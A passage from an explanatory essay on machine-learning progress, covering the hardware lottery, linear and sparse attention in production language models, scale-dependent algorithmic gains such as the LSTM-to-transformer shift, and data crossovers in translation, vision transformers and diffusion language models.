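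That is good evidence that an unusual architecture can lose speed on specialised chips, but it doesn't show that capsule networks would have beaten the established image networks on better hardware, and Hooker doesn't claim that it does. Developing new chips to fix the problem is also slow. In 2020 she estimated that a new generation costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, which pays off only if the chips' intended use lasts more than three years. Chip designers therefore have good reason to design for methods that already have a market.

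### Replacing full attention in production

Between 2025 and 2026, several companies tried to replace full attention in the models they offer to customers. These attempts are the best recent test of the hardware lottery, although they changed only one part of the architecture and kept the text, the training signal and most of the software.

The companies had a strong motive. In full attention, the work grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to store the keys and values of every earlier token in what engineers call the KV cache. Linear attention replaces this growing store with one matrix of fixed size, S, which it updates at each token. In the version used by Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, the rule is

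S(t) = α(t) · S(t−1) · (I − 2β(t) · k(t)k(t)ᵀ) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

y(t) = S(t) · q(t)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value of token t, I is the identity matrix, and y is the output. The factor α lets old content fade, the bracket changes what S already holds under the key k, and the last term writes in the new value. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, S takes up roughly 1 megabyte per layer, compared with 128 megabytes for a common form of full attention.

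A matrix of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information, so models with only linear attention have trouble copying or recalling exact passages. Most developers therefore build hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. Developers can also reduce computation with sliding-window attention, which covers only the last few thousand tokens, or sparse attention, which selects a limited number of earlier tokens from anywhere in the text.

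The Chinese company MiniMax used a hybrid with linear attention in its Text-01 model, then returned to full attention in M2. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (October 2025). The main reason was quality. The hybrid had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. MiniMax developed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. Sun did not trust the result, because nobody knew whether the tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model.

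MiniMax also tried sliding windows in M2 itself. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the scores for full attention and for a hybrid:

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a language from a book in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
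| Fixing software bugs (SWE-verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, telecoms (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service, retail (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The hybrid did about as well on short texts and much worse on some long ones. But MiniMax converted these models to sliding windows partway through pre-training. Sun thinks the attention patterns used for retrieval had already formed by then and that further training could hardly change them. A model trained with sliding windows from the start might have done better, just as Muon worked best on models trained with it from the start.

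The infrastructure reasons applied more to linear attention than to sliding windows. Many linear designs were memory-bound even in training. They were also more sensitive to low-precision numbers and lacked ready support for prefix caching. It was unclear how to combine them with speculative decoding, in which a faster draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Sun wrote that linear attention should, in theory, start to need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax would have had to fix these problems to get near that crossover point. He thought they all looked solvable.

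Numerical precision belongs on both lists, because MiniMax's M1 model had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. But quality seems to have been the deciding factor. Sun called it "non-negotiable" and considered evaluation a bigger bottleneck than architecture. The hardware lottery therefore explains only part of MiniMax's decision. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), by a researcher whose team was building hybrids, objected at the time to the popular reading that MiniMax had declared efficient attention dead.

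**Hybrids that matched full attention.** Moonshot published a much more favourable result in the same week. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a hybrid with a full-attention model trained with an identical recipe. The hybrid had 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active per token, and did better on every task evaluated. It had three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, so its KV cache was up to 75% smaller, and it generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. An identical recipe can still favour one model, as the optimizer studies showed, and Moonshot had an interest in the outcome.

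Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI offer a more open comparison. They replaced the sliding-window layers in the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model with linear ones and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer, which are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2.0. After small changes to the layers' dimensions, the hybrid also trained about as fast as the original, so the missing kernels no longer slowed training at this size. The hybrid was slightly worse at code after pre-training but caught up after a further stage of training. The comparison does not show how linear layers perform against a model with full attention in every layer, since most of Olmo 3's layers used sliding windows.

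By 2026, some large commercial models used hybrids of linear and full attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined 12 released models from four hybrid families, with up to 397 billion weights. Kimi K3, released that July, has 2.8 trillion weights. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers.

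The larger model still needed new engineering, including a change to the mathematics. Each linear layer in Kimi Linear has decay factors like α, and the kernel processes a chunk of text at once by dividing out the accumulated decay. According to a newsletter review of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, Kimi Linear had no lower limit on these factors, so the quotients could become too large for the chip's 16-bit number format. The software therefore had to use a slower method for pairs of positions within blocks of 16 tokens. In K3, Moonshot kept the logarithm of each factor at or above −5. Over 16 tokens the quotient can then reach at most e^80, or about 5.5 × 10^34, which is below the format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10^38, so the whole calculation can run as matrix multiplication.

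Serving took more work than Moonshot had expected in 2025, when *Kimi Linear* stated that the new layers required no changes to existing caching software. With K3, the company acknowledged "new challenges for conventional prefix caching". A KV cache has separate entries for each token, so a server can reuse the opening of a text up to any point. The matrix S mixes all the earlier tokens, so a server can resume only from a point where it saved a copy of S. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, singles out this problem. They worked on the integration with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD before Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot contributed the caching code. It also published its attention kernels, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports. An early version of K3 did most of the late kernel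 optimisation.

These efforts seem to have brought the text length at which linear attention becomes faster than full attention close to the theoretical figure, which Sun had put at a few thousand tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which linear attention was faster from about 8,000 tokens.

MiniMax has since given up full attention again, but it chose a replacement that could reuse existing software and run on many types of GPU. Its M3 model uses the sparse attention of Lai and colleagues, in which each position attends to at most 2,048 tokens. In their tests on models with 109 billion weights, the sparse model scored 67.2 on MMLU after 3 trillion training tokens and the full-attention model scored 67.0. Their losses were almost identical throughout training. A trained full-attention model that was converted to sparse attention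 and then trained further on long texts averaged 72.1 on a 128,000-token test, compared with 72.0 for full attention. It scored 1.4 points lower at finding common words, compared with a loss of 18 points in the sliding-window experiment. The quality problem in M2 therefore did not apply to every form of attention that uses less compute than full attention.

Sparse attention increased speed by less than it reduced computation. At a million tokens, it needed 28.4 times fewer FLOP per token, but even with purpose-built kernels it processed input only 14.2 times as fast and generated output only 7.6 times as fast. The speedup was smaller because selecting blocks takes time, memory access is irregular, and frequently selected blocks create uneven workloads.

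DeepSeek took a similar route with V4, which compresses older text and, in some layers, attends only to selected parts of it. With a million tokens of context, the larger version of V4 needs 27% as many FLOP per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor. Raschka cautions that these figures describe the whole model, which also differs in training data, numerical precision and software. In November 2026, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which keeps K3's 69 linear-attention layers. Raschka notes that it replaces the other 24 layers, which used full attention, with sparse-attention layers.

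### Delay or lasting failure?

Neural networks and linear attention, the two ideas whose history we can follow to the end, were both delayed and then succeeded. Neural networks were held back for about three decades until a suitable chip became cheap. Linear attention, which researchers proposed around 2020, took about five years to reach large commercial models and ran on existing chips. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the delay is plausibly longer when a method needs new hardware than when it needs new kernels. A good fit with existing tools did not guarantee success, since symbolic AI, which works with hand-written facts and rules, had suitable programming languages for decades and still lost its lead.

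However, these cases are a biased sample. If poor hardware permanently stopped a good idea, its published results would look just like those of a bad idea. Hooker admits that we can rarely know how an idea would have done on different hardware. The evidence therefore supports the claim that poor hardware can delay a good idea, but doesn't settle whether it can make one fail permanently.

A delay can also change what eventually succeeds. Linear attention came into use mostly as part of hybrids, and K3's version has a decay rule adjusted to fit a number format. Meanwhile, sparse attention gave the established method some of the same savings on long texts, so a rival that takes too long to develop may lose its main advantage.

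How fast a new learning principle runs on current chips depends largely on whether its basic operations reduce to matrix multiplication. Hooker points out that the brain seems to learn through local changes and does not activate the whole network for every input, and neither fits current chips well. Byrnes expects brain-like learning to need very little compute, but that alone would not make it fast. A method running at 1% utilization must use 40 times fewer FLOP to finish as quickly as one running at 40%.

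## Advantages that appear only at large scale

The number of FLOP a new method saves can depend on the size of the training run. Even with good settings and fast software, a method may therefore do worse than existing ones in every small test but better in a large one. Most of the evidence concerns architectures, with a little on recipes and training signals and none on new learning principles.

### Compute-equivalent gain as a function

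Gundlach and colleagues replace the single compute-equivalent gain with a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach a certain loss, the new method needs C/f(C), so a value below 1 means the new method needs more compute. f(C) may be undefined if one of the methods levels off before reaching that loss.

Suppose the loss above the irreducible level is a/C^p for the old method and b/C^q for the new one. When the two reach the same loss,

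a / C^p = b / (C/f)^q

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, f is the same at every scale and the two scaling laws are parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If q is larger than p, the new method's line is steeper and f keeps growing. The lines cross, at f = 1, when C = (b/a)^(1/(q − p)).

In an invented example, the old method's loss above the irreducible level falls as C^−0.05 and the new method's as C^−0.06, but the new method's constant is 10^0.2, or about 1.58, times larger. Then

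f(C) = C^(1/6) / 10^(10/3)

| Compute (FLOP) | f(C) | New method's loss above the irreducible level, at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.1 | 15% higher |
| 10^18 | 0.46 | 5% higher |
| 10^20 | 1 | equal |
| 10^26 | 10 | 13% lower |

At 10^18 FLOP, the new method needs about 2.2 times as much compute, so a researcher with that budget would probably drop it. At 10^26 FLOP it needs only a tenth as much. Tests at several sizes could reveal the steeper slope, but they would have to be precise. Between 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP, the new method's disadvantage in loss above the irreducible level shrinks only from 10% to 5%, and tuning mistakes can easily be that large. If poor settings add 5% to the new method's loss above the irreducible level at every scale, the crossover point moves from 10^20 to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

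### From the LSTM to the transformer

The main evidence for a real case of this kind comes from the same study. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language models became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million weights, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The individual gains were small:

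| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding the positions of tokens | 1.44 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rescaling each layer's input instead of its output | 1.87 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

These gains also don't multiply. When the researchers reverted four components at once to approximate an early transformer, they measured a difference of 1.33 times, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55 times. For the whole step from the LSTM to a modern transformer, they measured 7.9 times, whereas multiplying predicted 21.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Ablations that revert one part of a well-tuned system may therefore overstate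 what that part contributed.

Next they trained transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 to 29 million weights, and LSTMs of many sizes, from 1.6 to 20.5 million weights, on the same web text. They searched for the best learning rate at 11 sizes of each architecture. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

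This difference explains why the gap widens. By these exponents, lowering the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 above the irreducible level takes about 98 times more compute with the LSTM and about 27 times more with the transformer. The gap therefore grows by a factor of about 3.6, from 7.9 times to 29. In the formula, f grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

The early-style transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.089, so its scaling line is almost parallel to the modern transformer's. A transformer trained with SGD also scaled much like one trained with AdamW. In these experiments, only the change from recurrence to attention produced a gain that clearly depended on scale.

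The second scale-dependent change the study identifies is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data, not in the architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and others recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model, so that the number of weights grew as C^0.73 and the training data only as C^0.27, where C is compute. The Chinchilla work of 2022 found that both should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla scaling law was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice. Their formula gives a gain from switching of almost exactly 1x (no saving) near 10^19 FLOP, 1.2x at 10^20 and about 7x at 10^23.

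A developer who compared the two rules at 10^19 FLOP would have seen no reason to switch. The older rule came from experiments on small models, where some of its mistakes were hard to notice. The calculation doesn't show how much developers actually gained, since many never disclosed which rule they followed.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. They estimate a gain of 352 times from replacing the LSTM with a transformer scaled by the older rule, 3.7 times from switching to the Chinchilla rule, and 2.6 times from everything that doesn't depend on scale. These gains multiply to about 3,360 times, so the researchers compare their shares on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. An earlier version of the study, which the research group MIT FutureTech summarised online,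 extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and gave 91%.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data and tokenizers may account for part of the difference. So may the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many subnetworks. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design doubles efficiency at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other estimates of the gain, 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates disagree on the size of the gain, but within each it grows with compute.

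The 2023 figures extrapolate the lines by nearly five orders of magnitude, because the largest transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND approximation. If the loss at 10^16 FLOP is held fixed, changing the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860 times.

The LSTM may also have been trained with worse settings. Most came from a 2017 study by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, including dropout, which is meant to stop a model memorising its training text. Dropout was badly suited to this much data, and removing it lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The researchers kept other inherited settings, including one that let gradients reach back only 32 tokens, a quarter of the training sequence. All the LSTMs in the main comparison had a single layer. Two layers did worse at every size the researchers tried, but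 deeper networks might still do better at larger sizes. The researchers found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that a thorough search for settings at every size might narrow the gap or change the slope.

### Newer recurrent networks

Later work suggests that recurrent networks need not fall further behind. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train LSTMs without processing the tokens one at a time. The method treats the network's states at all L positions as the unknowns in L equations. It guesses all the states at once, replaces the equations with a linear approximation around the guess, solves that in parallel, and repeats from the improved guess. Each solution takes about log2(L) parallel steps, or 13 for 8,192 tokens, and three rounds were enough for the networks tested. The implementation ran up to 665 times faster than a plain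 sequential one.

Danieli and colleagues used this method to train a modified LSTM with 7 billion weights, and its predictions were about as good as those of transformers of similar size. If the gap had kept widening as the small experiments suggest, an LSTM that large should have been far behind. However, they simplified the LSTM's internal connections to make the parallel solution practical, and they matched the models by size rather than by compute. Their result therefore doesn't refute the steeper slope, but it suggests that part of the slope may be specific to one old version of the LSTM.

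*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), the largest scaling study of a recurrent alternative to the transformer, found almost no difference in slope between the two. It compared transformers with xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM that can be trained in parallel, over 672 training runs with 80 million to 7 billion weights and 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM models had a lower loss at every compute budget. At 22 tokens per weight, the fitted exponent was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM, so xLSTM's lead was roughly constant across scales. If the small difference in exponents is real, the transformer would slowly catch up. These exponents describe the total loss, without subtracting the irreducible part, so they aren't comparable with the 0.093 and 0.067 above.

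Beck and colleagues attribute the lead to the amount of compute that attention requires. Because xLSTM uses less compute to combine information from different positions, the same compute budget can train a larger model. This advantage grew as they lengthened the training sequences from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. A method's gain can therefore stay nearly constant as compute grows but increase with another dimension of scale, such as sequence length. These results call for some caution because some of the researchers work for NXAI, the company behind the xLSTM code, and the team adapted the training recipe for both architectures from an earlier xLSTM model.

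Merrill and colleagues also ran a scaling study before training their 7-billion-weight hybrid. They trained a transformer, a model with only linear-attention layers, and a hybrid at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights, and measured each at five amounts of data. The three architectures had statistically indistinguishable scaling exponents. When they forced the exponents to be equal, the hybrid had a clearly smaller constant for data, 83.7 compared with 94.9, so it learned more from the same text at any scale.

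They also projected how many fewer tokens each architecture would need than a transformer of the same size, using a fit that let all the constants vary. Between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, the hybrid's projected saving rose from 1.3 times to 1.9 times, and the purely linear model went from needing more data than the transformer (0.82 times) to needing less (1.7 times). The 95% intervals at 70 billion weights run from 0.71 to 5.81 for the hybrid and from 0.57 to 4.23 for the linear model. Both include no saving at all, so the apparent resemblance to the invented example may not be real.

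Even good extrapolations may not be accurate enough to rank architectures. The formulas were fitted only to models with at most 1 billion weights, yet they predicted the final loss of both 7-billion-weight models to within 0.3%. The error was 1.7% for a 32-billion-weight transformer. The projected difference between the hybrid and the transformer at 10^22 FLOP is only 1.8%.

Merrill and colleagues offer a theory of why an architecture might change the constant but not the exponent. In this theory, a language model learns many separate tasks, and the k-th most common task appears in the text with frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1). The model learns each task once it has seen enough examples of it, so more data lets it learn rarer tasks. The loss falls with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(α+1)), so the exponent depends only on how common the tasks are. An architecture that represents some tasks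 more easily needs fewer examples of them, which lowers the constant.

If this theory is right, steeper slopes for new architectures should be rare, and the LSTM result needs another explanation, such as poor tuning at the larger sizes. But the theory is heavily simplified, and one of the team's own experiments fits it poorly. In that experiment, a version of the linear layer that should in theory be less capable scaled about as well as the full version.

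A disadvantage can also grow with scale, as it does for some state-space models, which are close relatives of linear attention. In the same set of experiments, a hybrid of attention and the state-space model Mamba-2 beat the transformer at most of the smaller sizes but did worse at 1 billion weights, scoring 0.698 to the transformer's 0.682 (lower is better). One size is weak evidence of a trend, but testing only smaller models would have led to the opposite conclusion.

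*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) measured the smallest network that could solve an artificial test of learning from examples in the prompt as the task grew. A transformer never needed a width of more than 24. Mamba-2 needed a state four times as large each time the task size doubled, reaching 4,096 at a task size of 64. At a task size of 128, no state tested was large enough, and doubling the state from 8,192 to 16,384 lowered the best score from 0.283 to 0.186. A larger state can do anything a smaller one can if part of it is left unused, so the drop suggests a training problem. The theoretical minimum state size also grows much more slowly than the size Mamba-2 needed. Better settings or longer training may therefore remove some of Mamba-2's disadvantage.

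The strongest evidence for a steeper slope comes from very small models and an old baseline, while the larger and newer comparisons mostly find parallel lines. This pattern may partly reflect a selection effect, because researchers seldom run a large scaling study of an architecture that has already lost at small sizes. The architectures with good data are therefore mostly ones that did well from the beginning, and a method like the one in the invented example would probably never have been tested at large scale.

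### Finding a method whose advantage grows

If the largest gains depend on scale, more compute also makes a better method easier to recognise. Forethought argues that this is true even of a poor implementation. If nobody had yet discovered the transformer, a very badly built one might today be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and researchers would still notice. Larger experiments would then partly replace good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and a new method would need less tuning to beat a well-tuned baseline.

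The invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a poor implementation makes the new method need five times as much compute as it should. At 10^20 FLOP, where a good implementation would break even, the new method then needs five times as much compute as the old one. It breaks even at about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 10^26 FLOP it needs half as much compute as the old method.

This calculation assumes that a poor implementation reduces performance by the same factor at every scale. That may not hold, because in the optimizer studies the flaws in SOAP's standard implementation and the original Muon's lack of weight decay both did more harm at larger scale. If the harm from such flaws grows as quickly as a method's underlying advantage, a larger experiment won't make that advantage easier to detect.

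Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so limited compute could prevent researchers from discovering them. A laboratory that tries a hundred ideas at 10^18 FLOP and scales up the best three would always reject the new method in the invented example. Testing all hundred at 10^22 FLOP would avoid this mistake but use 10,000 times as much compute. Measuring slopes at several small sizes takes less compute but can be inconclusive. Merrill and colleagues' projections had wide intervals even with 35 measurements per architecture.

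Small tests may also favour a method that does harm at large scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that removing low-quality text helps at small budgets but becomes harmful at sufficiently large ones.

Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would slow progress more than earlier estimates suggest, because developers under the cap couldn't use the gains that appear above it. It also concludes that a policy that lets training runs grow while trying to slow research on algorithms would probably fail, because the growing runs would make better methods increasingly obvious. This second conclusion is the weaker of the two and depends on the assumption about poor implementations. Forethought also notes that the past may be a poor guide to what researchers could find with a fixed but much larger amount of compute, because methods might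 exist at that scale that nobody has had reason to try.

For changes to the training signal, the evidence is mostly indirect. A model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn anything from RLVR. In 64 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds once in 20 tries has a 96% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 0.6% chance. A small model may therefore learn almost nothing from problems that a larger one would learn a lot from. Forethought considers it likely that RLVR works better at larger scale, but knows of no study that has measured f(C) for it. Such a study would be hard to design because RLVR follows several other training stages that also affect the result.

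A new learning principle could have its crossover point, the scale at which it overtakes existing methods, almost anywhere. Byrnes expects brain-like learning to need very little compute. In that case the crossover would be low, and a small group could find it with ordinary equipment. If the crossover were high, the same principle could look useless for years, and its early failures would not be evidence against it.

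## Data: how much a new method needs and what kind

A new method can have a crossover point in data as well as in compute. It performs worse than the established method on a small dataset and better on a large one, so a developer who cannot get enough data never sees the advantage. A new paradigm may also need less data because it learns more from each example, or it may replace the old data requirement by learning from something the established method did not use.

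The kind of data matters as much as the amount. Language models pre-train on text that people wrote for other purposes. Image classifiers and translation systems learn from labelled examples that somebody has to produce, such as photographs labelled with what they show or sentences paired with their translations. RLVR needs tasks with checkable answers. A robot or a game-playing program needs a real or simulated environment that responds to its actions. A method that learns only by acting can make little direct use of text, even trillions of tokens of it.

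Developers also choose how much compute to use on each example. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, training a model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP per token on each pass. A model ten times as large therefore uses ten times as much compute on the same token, and a second pass doubles the amount. Sample efficiency, which is how much a method learns from a given amount of data, can improve through a better learning rule or through more compute per example. A comparison that holds only the data equal cannot separate these two effects.

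### Translation, where tuning moved the crossover

Machine translation is the best-documented case of a new method overtaking an older one as training data grows. The older method, phrase-based statistical translation, collects pairs of matching phrases from translated texts and combines them with a separate model of which word sequences are common in the target language. Neural translation trains a single network to do the whole job. The two methods are very different, but both kinds of system learned from the same translated sentences.

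Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared neural and phrase-based translation when Google and other companies were already adopting the neural method. They trained English–Spanish systems of both kinds on 385.7 million words of translated text, then on half of it, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1024. They also tested a third set of systems, which were phrase-based but had a language model built from about 2 billion words of extra text. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

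| English words of translated text | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with extra text | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 million | 19.6 | 24.9 | 11.9 |
| 6.0 million | 22.2 | 26.9 | 18.2 |
| 12.1 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96.4 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 192.9 million | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| 385.7 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

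In Koehn and Knowles's experiments, each doubling of the data added about 1.2 points to the phrase-based system's score and about 3 to the neural system's. The neural system overtook the ordinary phrase-based system at about 15 million words, and the phrase-based system with extra text somewhere between 96 and 193 million. With the smallest dataset, the neural system translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into fluent but unrelated Spanish about a coordinating body and the announcement of self-determination.

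Two years later, Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that the neural systems in such comparisons had used settings meant for large datasets. They translated German TED talks into English, using between 100,000 and 3.2 million words of training text, and started from a neural system close to the one in the earlier study. Then they changed it step by step:

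| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.87 | 26.60 |
| Neural, original settings | 0.00 | 25.70 |
| With newer architecture and training tricks | 7.20 | 31.93 |
| With a smaller vocabulary | 12.10 | not tested |
| With smaller batches | 12.40 | 31.97 |
| With heavier dropout | 15.87 | 33.60 |
| With learning rate, depth and other settings retuned | 16.57 | 32.80 |

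With a vocabulary of 14,000 words and word fragments, most entries appear too rarely in 100,000 words of text for the network to learn what they mean. Cutting the vocabulary to about 2,000 entries splits rare words into fragments that appear often. Heavier dropout, which here also hid whole words at random, made it harder for the network to memorise its few sentences.

With the original settings, the neural system still scored below the phrase-based one at 3.2 million words. With the new settings, it scored higher at every size tested, so the crossover fell by a factor of more than 32 on the same data. Treating the 2017 curves as a property of neural translation would have wrongly suggested that it was useless for most of the world's languages. The result also held for Korean–English, with about 94,000 sentence pairs. The tuned neural system scored 10.37, compared with 6.57 for the phrase-based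 system and 2.93 for the untuned neural one.

At 100,000 words, the smallest size, the neural system led by only 0.7 points, and Sennrich and Zhang gave neither system any extra text. In the earlier study, extra text had added 5.4 points to the phrase-based system at 0.4 million words, so a phrase-based system with a large English language model might well have stayed ahead. Sennrich and Zhang reasonably reply that neural systems can now use such text too, but their experiment doesn't show which system would win if both did. Part of the neural system's improvement also came from a better architecture, not just from tuning.

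The best settings depended on the amount of data. The final retuning improved results with 100,000 words but made them 0.8 points worse with 3.2 million. A new method therefore needs retuning for datasets of a very different size, and the advice from its most successful uses will mostly concern large datasets.

Neural translation also lost more quality than phrase-based translation when the text differed from its training data. Koehn and Knowles trained separate German–English systems of both types on legal, medical, software, religious and subtitle text. The neural system trained on medical text scored 39.4 on medical text, against 43.5 for the phrase-based one, but only 3.9 on legal text, against 10.2. When translating the German for "Look around you," the phrase-based systems tended to leave words untranslated, while the neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own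 souls."

### Vision transformers

Image recognition followed a similar course in less time. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from examples. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled pictures, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on some 300 million pictures from a private Google collection, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks.

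Few laboratories had 300 million labelled pictures, as Google did. Within months, Touvron and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained the same 86-million-weight architecture on ImageNet alone, using one computer with eight GPUs for under three days. Its accuracy rose from about 78% to 83.1%. They had mainly changed the training recipe, using far more augmentation, which means showing the network altered copies of each picture, for instance cropped, recoloured or blended with another. They reached up to 85.2% by also training the transformer to imitate a convolutional network's answers.

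That last step suggests that a new method short of data can often use the established method as its teacher, but only if both handle the same kind of data. The transformer could learn from a convolutional network because both classify pictures. An agent that learns from physical experience could learn much less from a text predictor.

The first published estimate of the new method's data needs was at least 32 times too high in translation and perhaps 200 times too high in vision. Both methods were mainly changes in architecture, and existing data turned out to be enough for them. We can't tell from these cases what would happen to a method whose training data nobody has started to collect.

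### How much text is left

The established method of training language models may run out of data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and some repeated use, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. The estimate is still the usual reference, though its interval is wide enough to cover very different situations.

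At the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 18 trillion tokens. A run that used all 300 trillion would need 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, so text would allow compute to grow another 270-fold. In practice, developers train smaller models on more text than the optimum because such models are cheaper to serve, so they reach the limit at less compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that current frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, already the same order of magnitude as the stock.

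The simplest response is to train on the same text again. Next-word models are usually trained on each token only once. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that Muennighoff and colleagues found up to four passes over the data to be nearly as good as fresh data. Further passes help less and less, and the model begins to memorise the data.

### More compute on the same text

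*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* concerns a different training signal. In masked diffusion, the software hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. Developers mostly keep the transformer and the text, so this is a much smaller change than a new learning principle. Diffusion began in image generation. The paper notes that versions that add continuous noise have been hard to scale on language, that masking has done better, and that earlier comparisons used only a single pass over the data.

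A next-word model gets the same prediction tasks in the same order each time it trains on a passage. A masked diffusion model gets new ones, because a passage of 1,000 tokens can be masked in 2^1000 different patterns. Diffusion learns more slowly at first because it has to learn many more tasks, but it keeps improving over many more passes through the data. With little data and enough compute, it overtakes the next-word model. The more unique text there is, the more compute it needs to do so.

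Ni and colleagues (2025) reported the same pattern in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained a diffusion model of 1.7 billion weights on 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code, repeated 150 times for a total of about 1.5 trillion tokens. It overtook a next-word model trained in matched conditions. In their experiments, the crossover came earlier with larger models and later with more or better data.

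The weakest part of these comparisons is the claim that conditions were matched. Next-word models are rarely trained on the same text 150 times, and their standard settings are meant for a single pass. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traced most of diffusion's advantage to the random hiding of input tokens, and found that dropout and weight decay produced similar gains. Ni and colleagues had added noise to the next-word model, which helped but did not close the gap. The two findings conflict on how much of the advantage is due to diffusion itself, and neither establishes how well a next-word model could perform with a training recipe developed for repeated data.

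Kim and colleagues (2025) worked on that recipe in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They fixed the data, mostly at 200 million tokens, and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. Under the usual recipe, more passes and larger models eventually raised the loss. The best weight decay was 30 times the standard value, and with it the loss kept falling as the model grew. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which lowered the achievable loss further.

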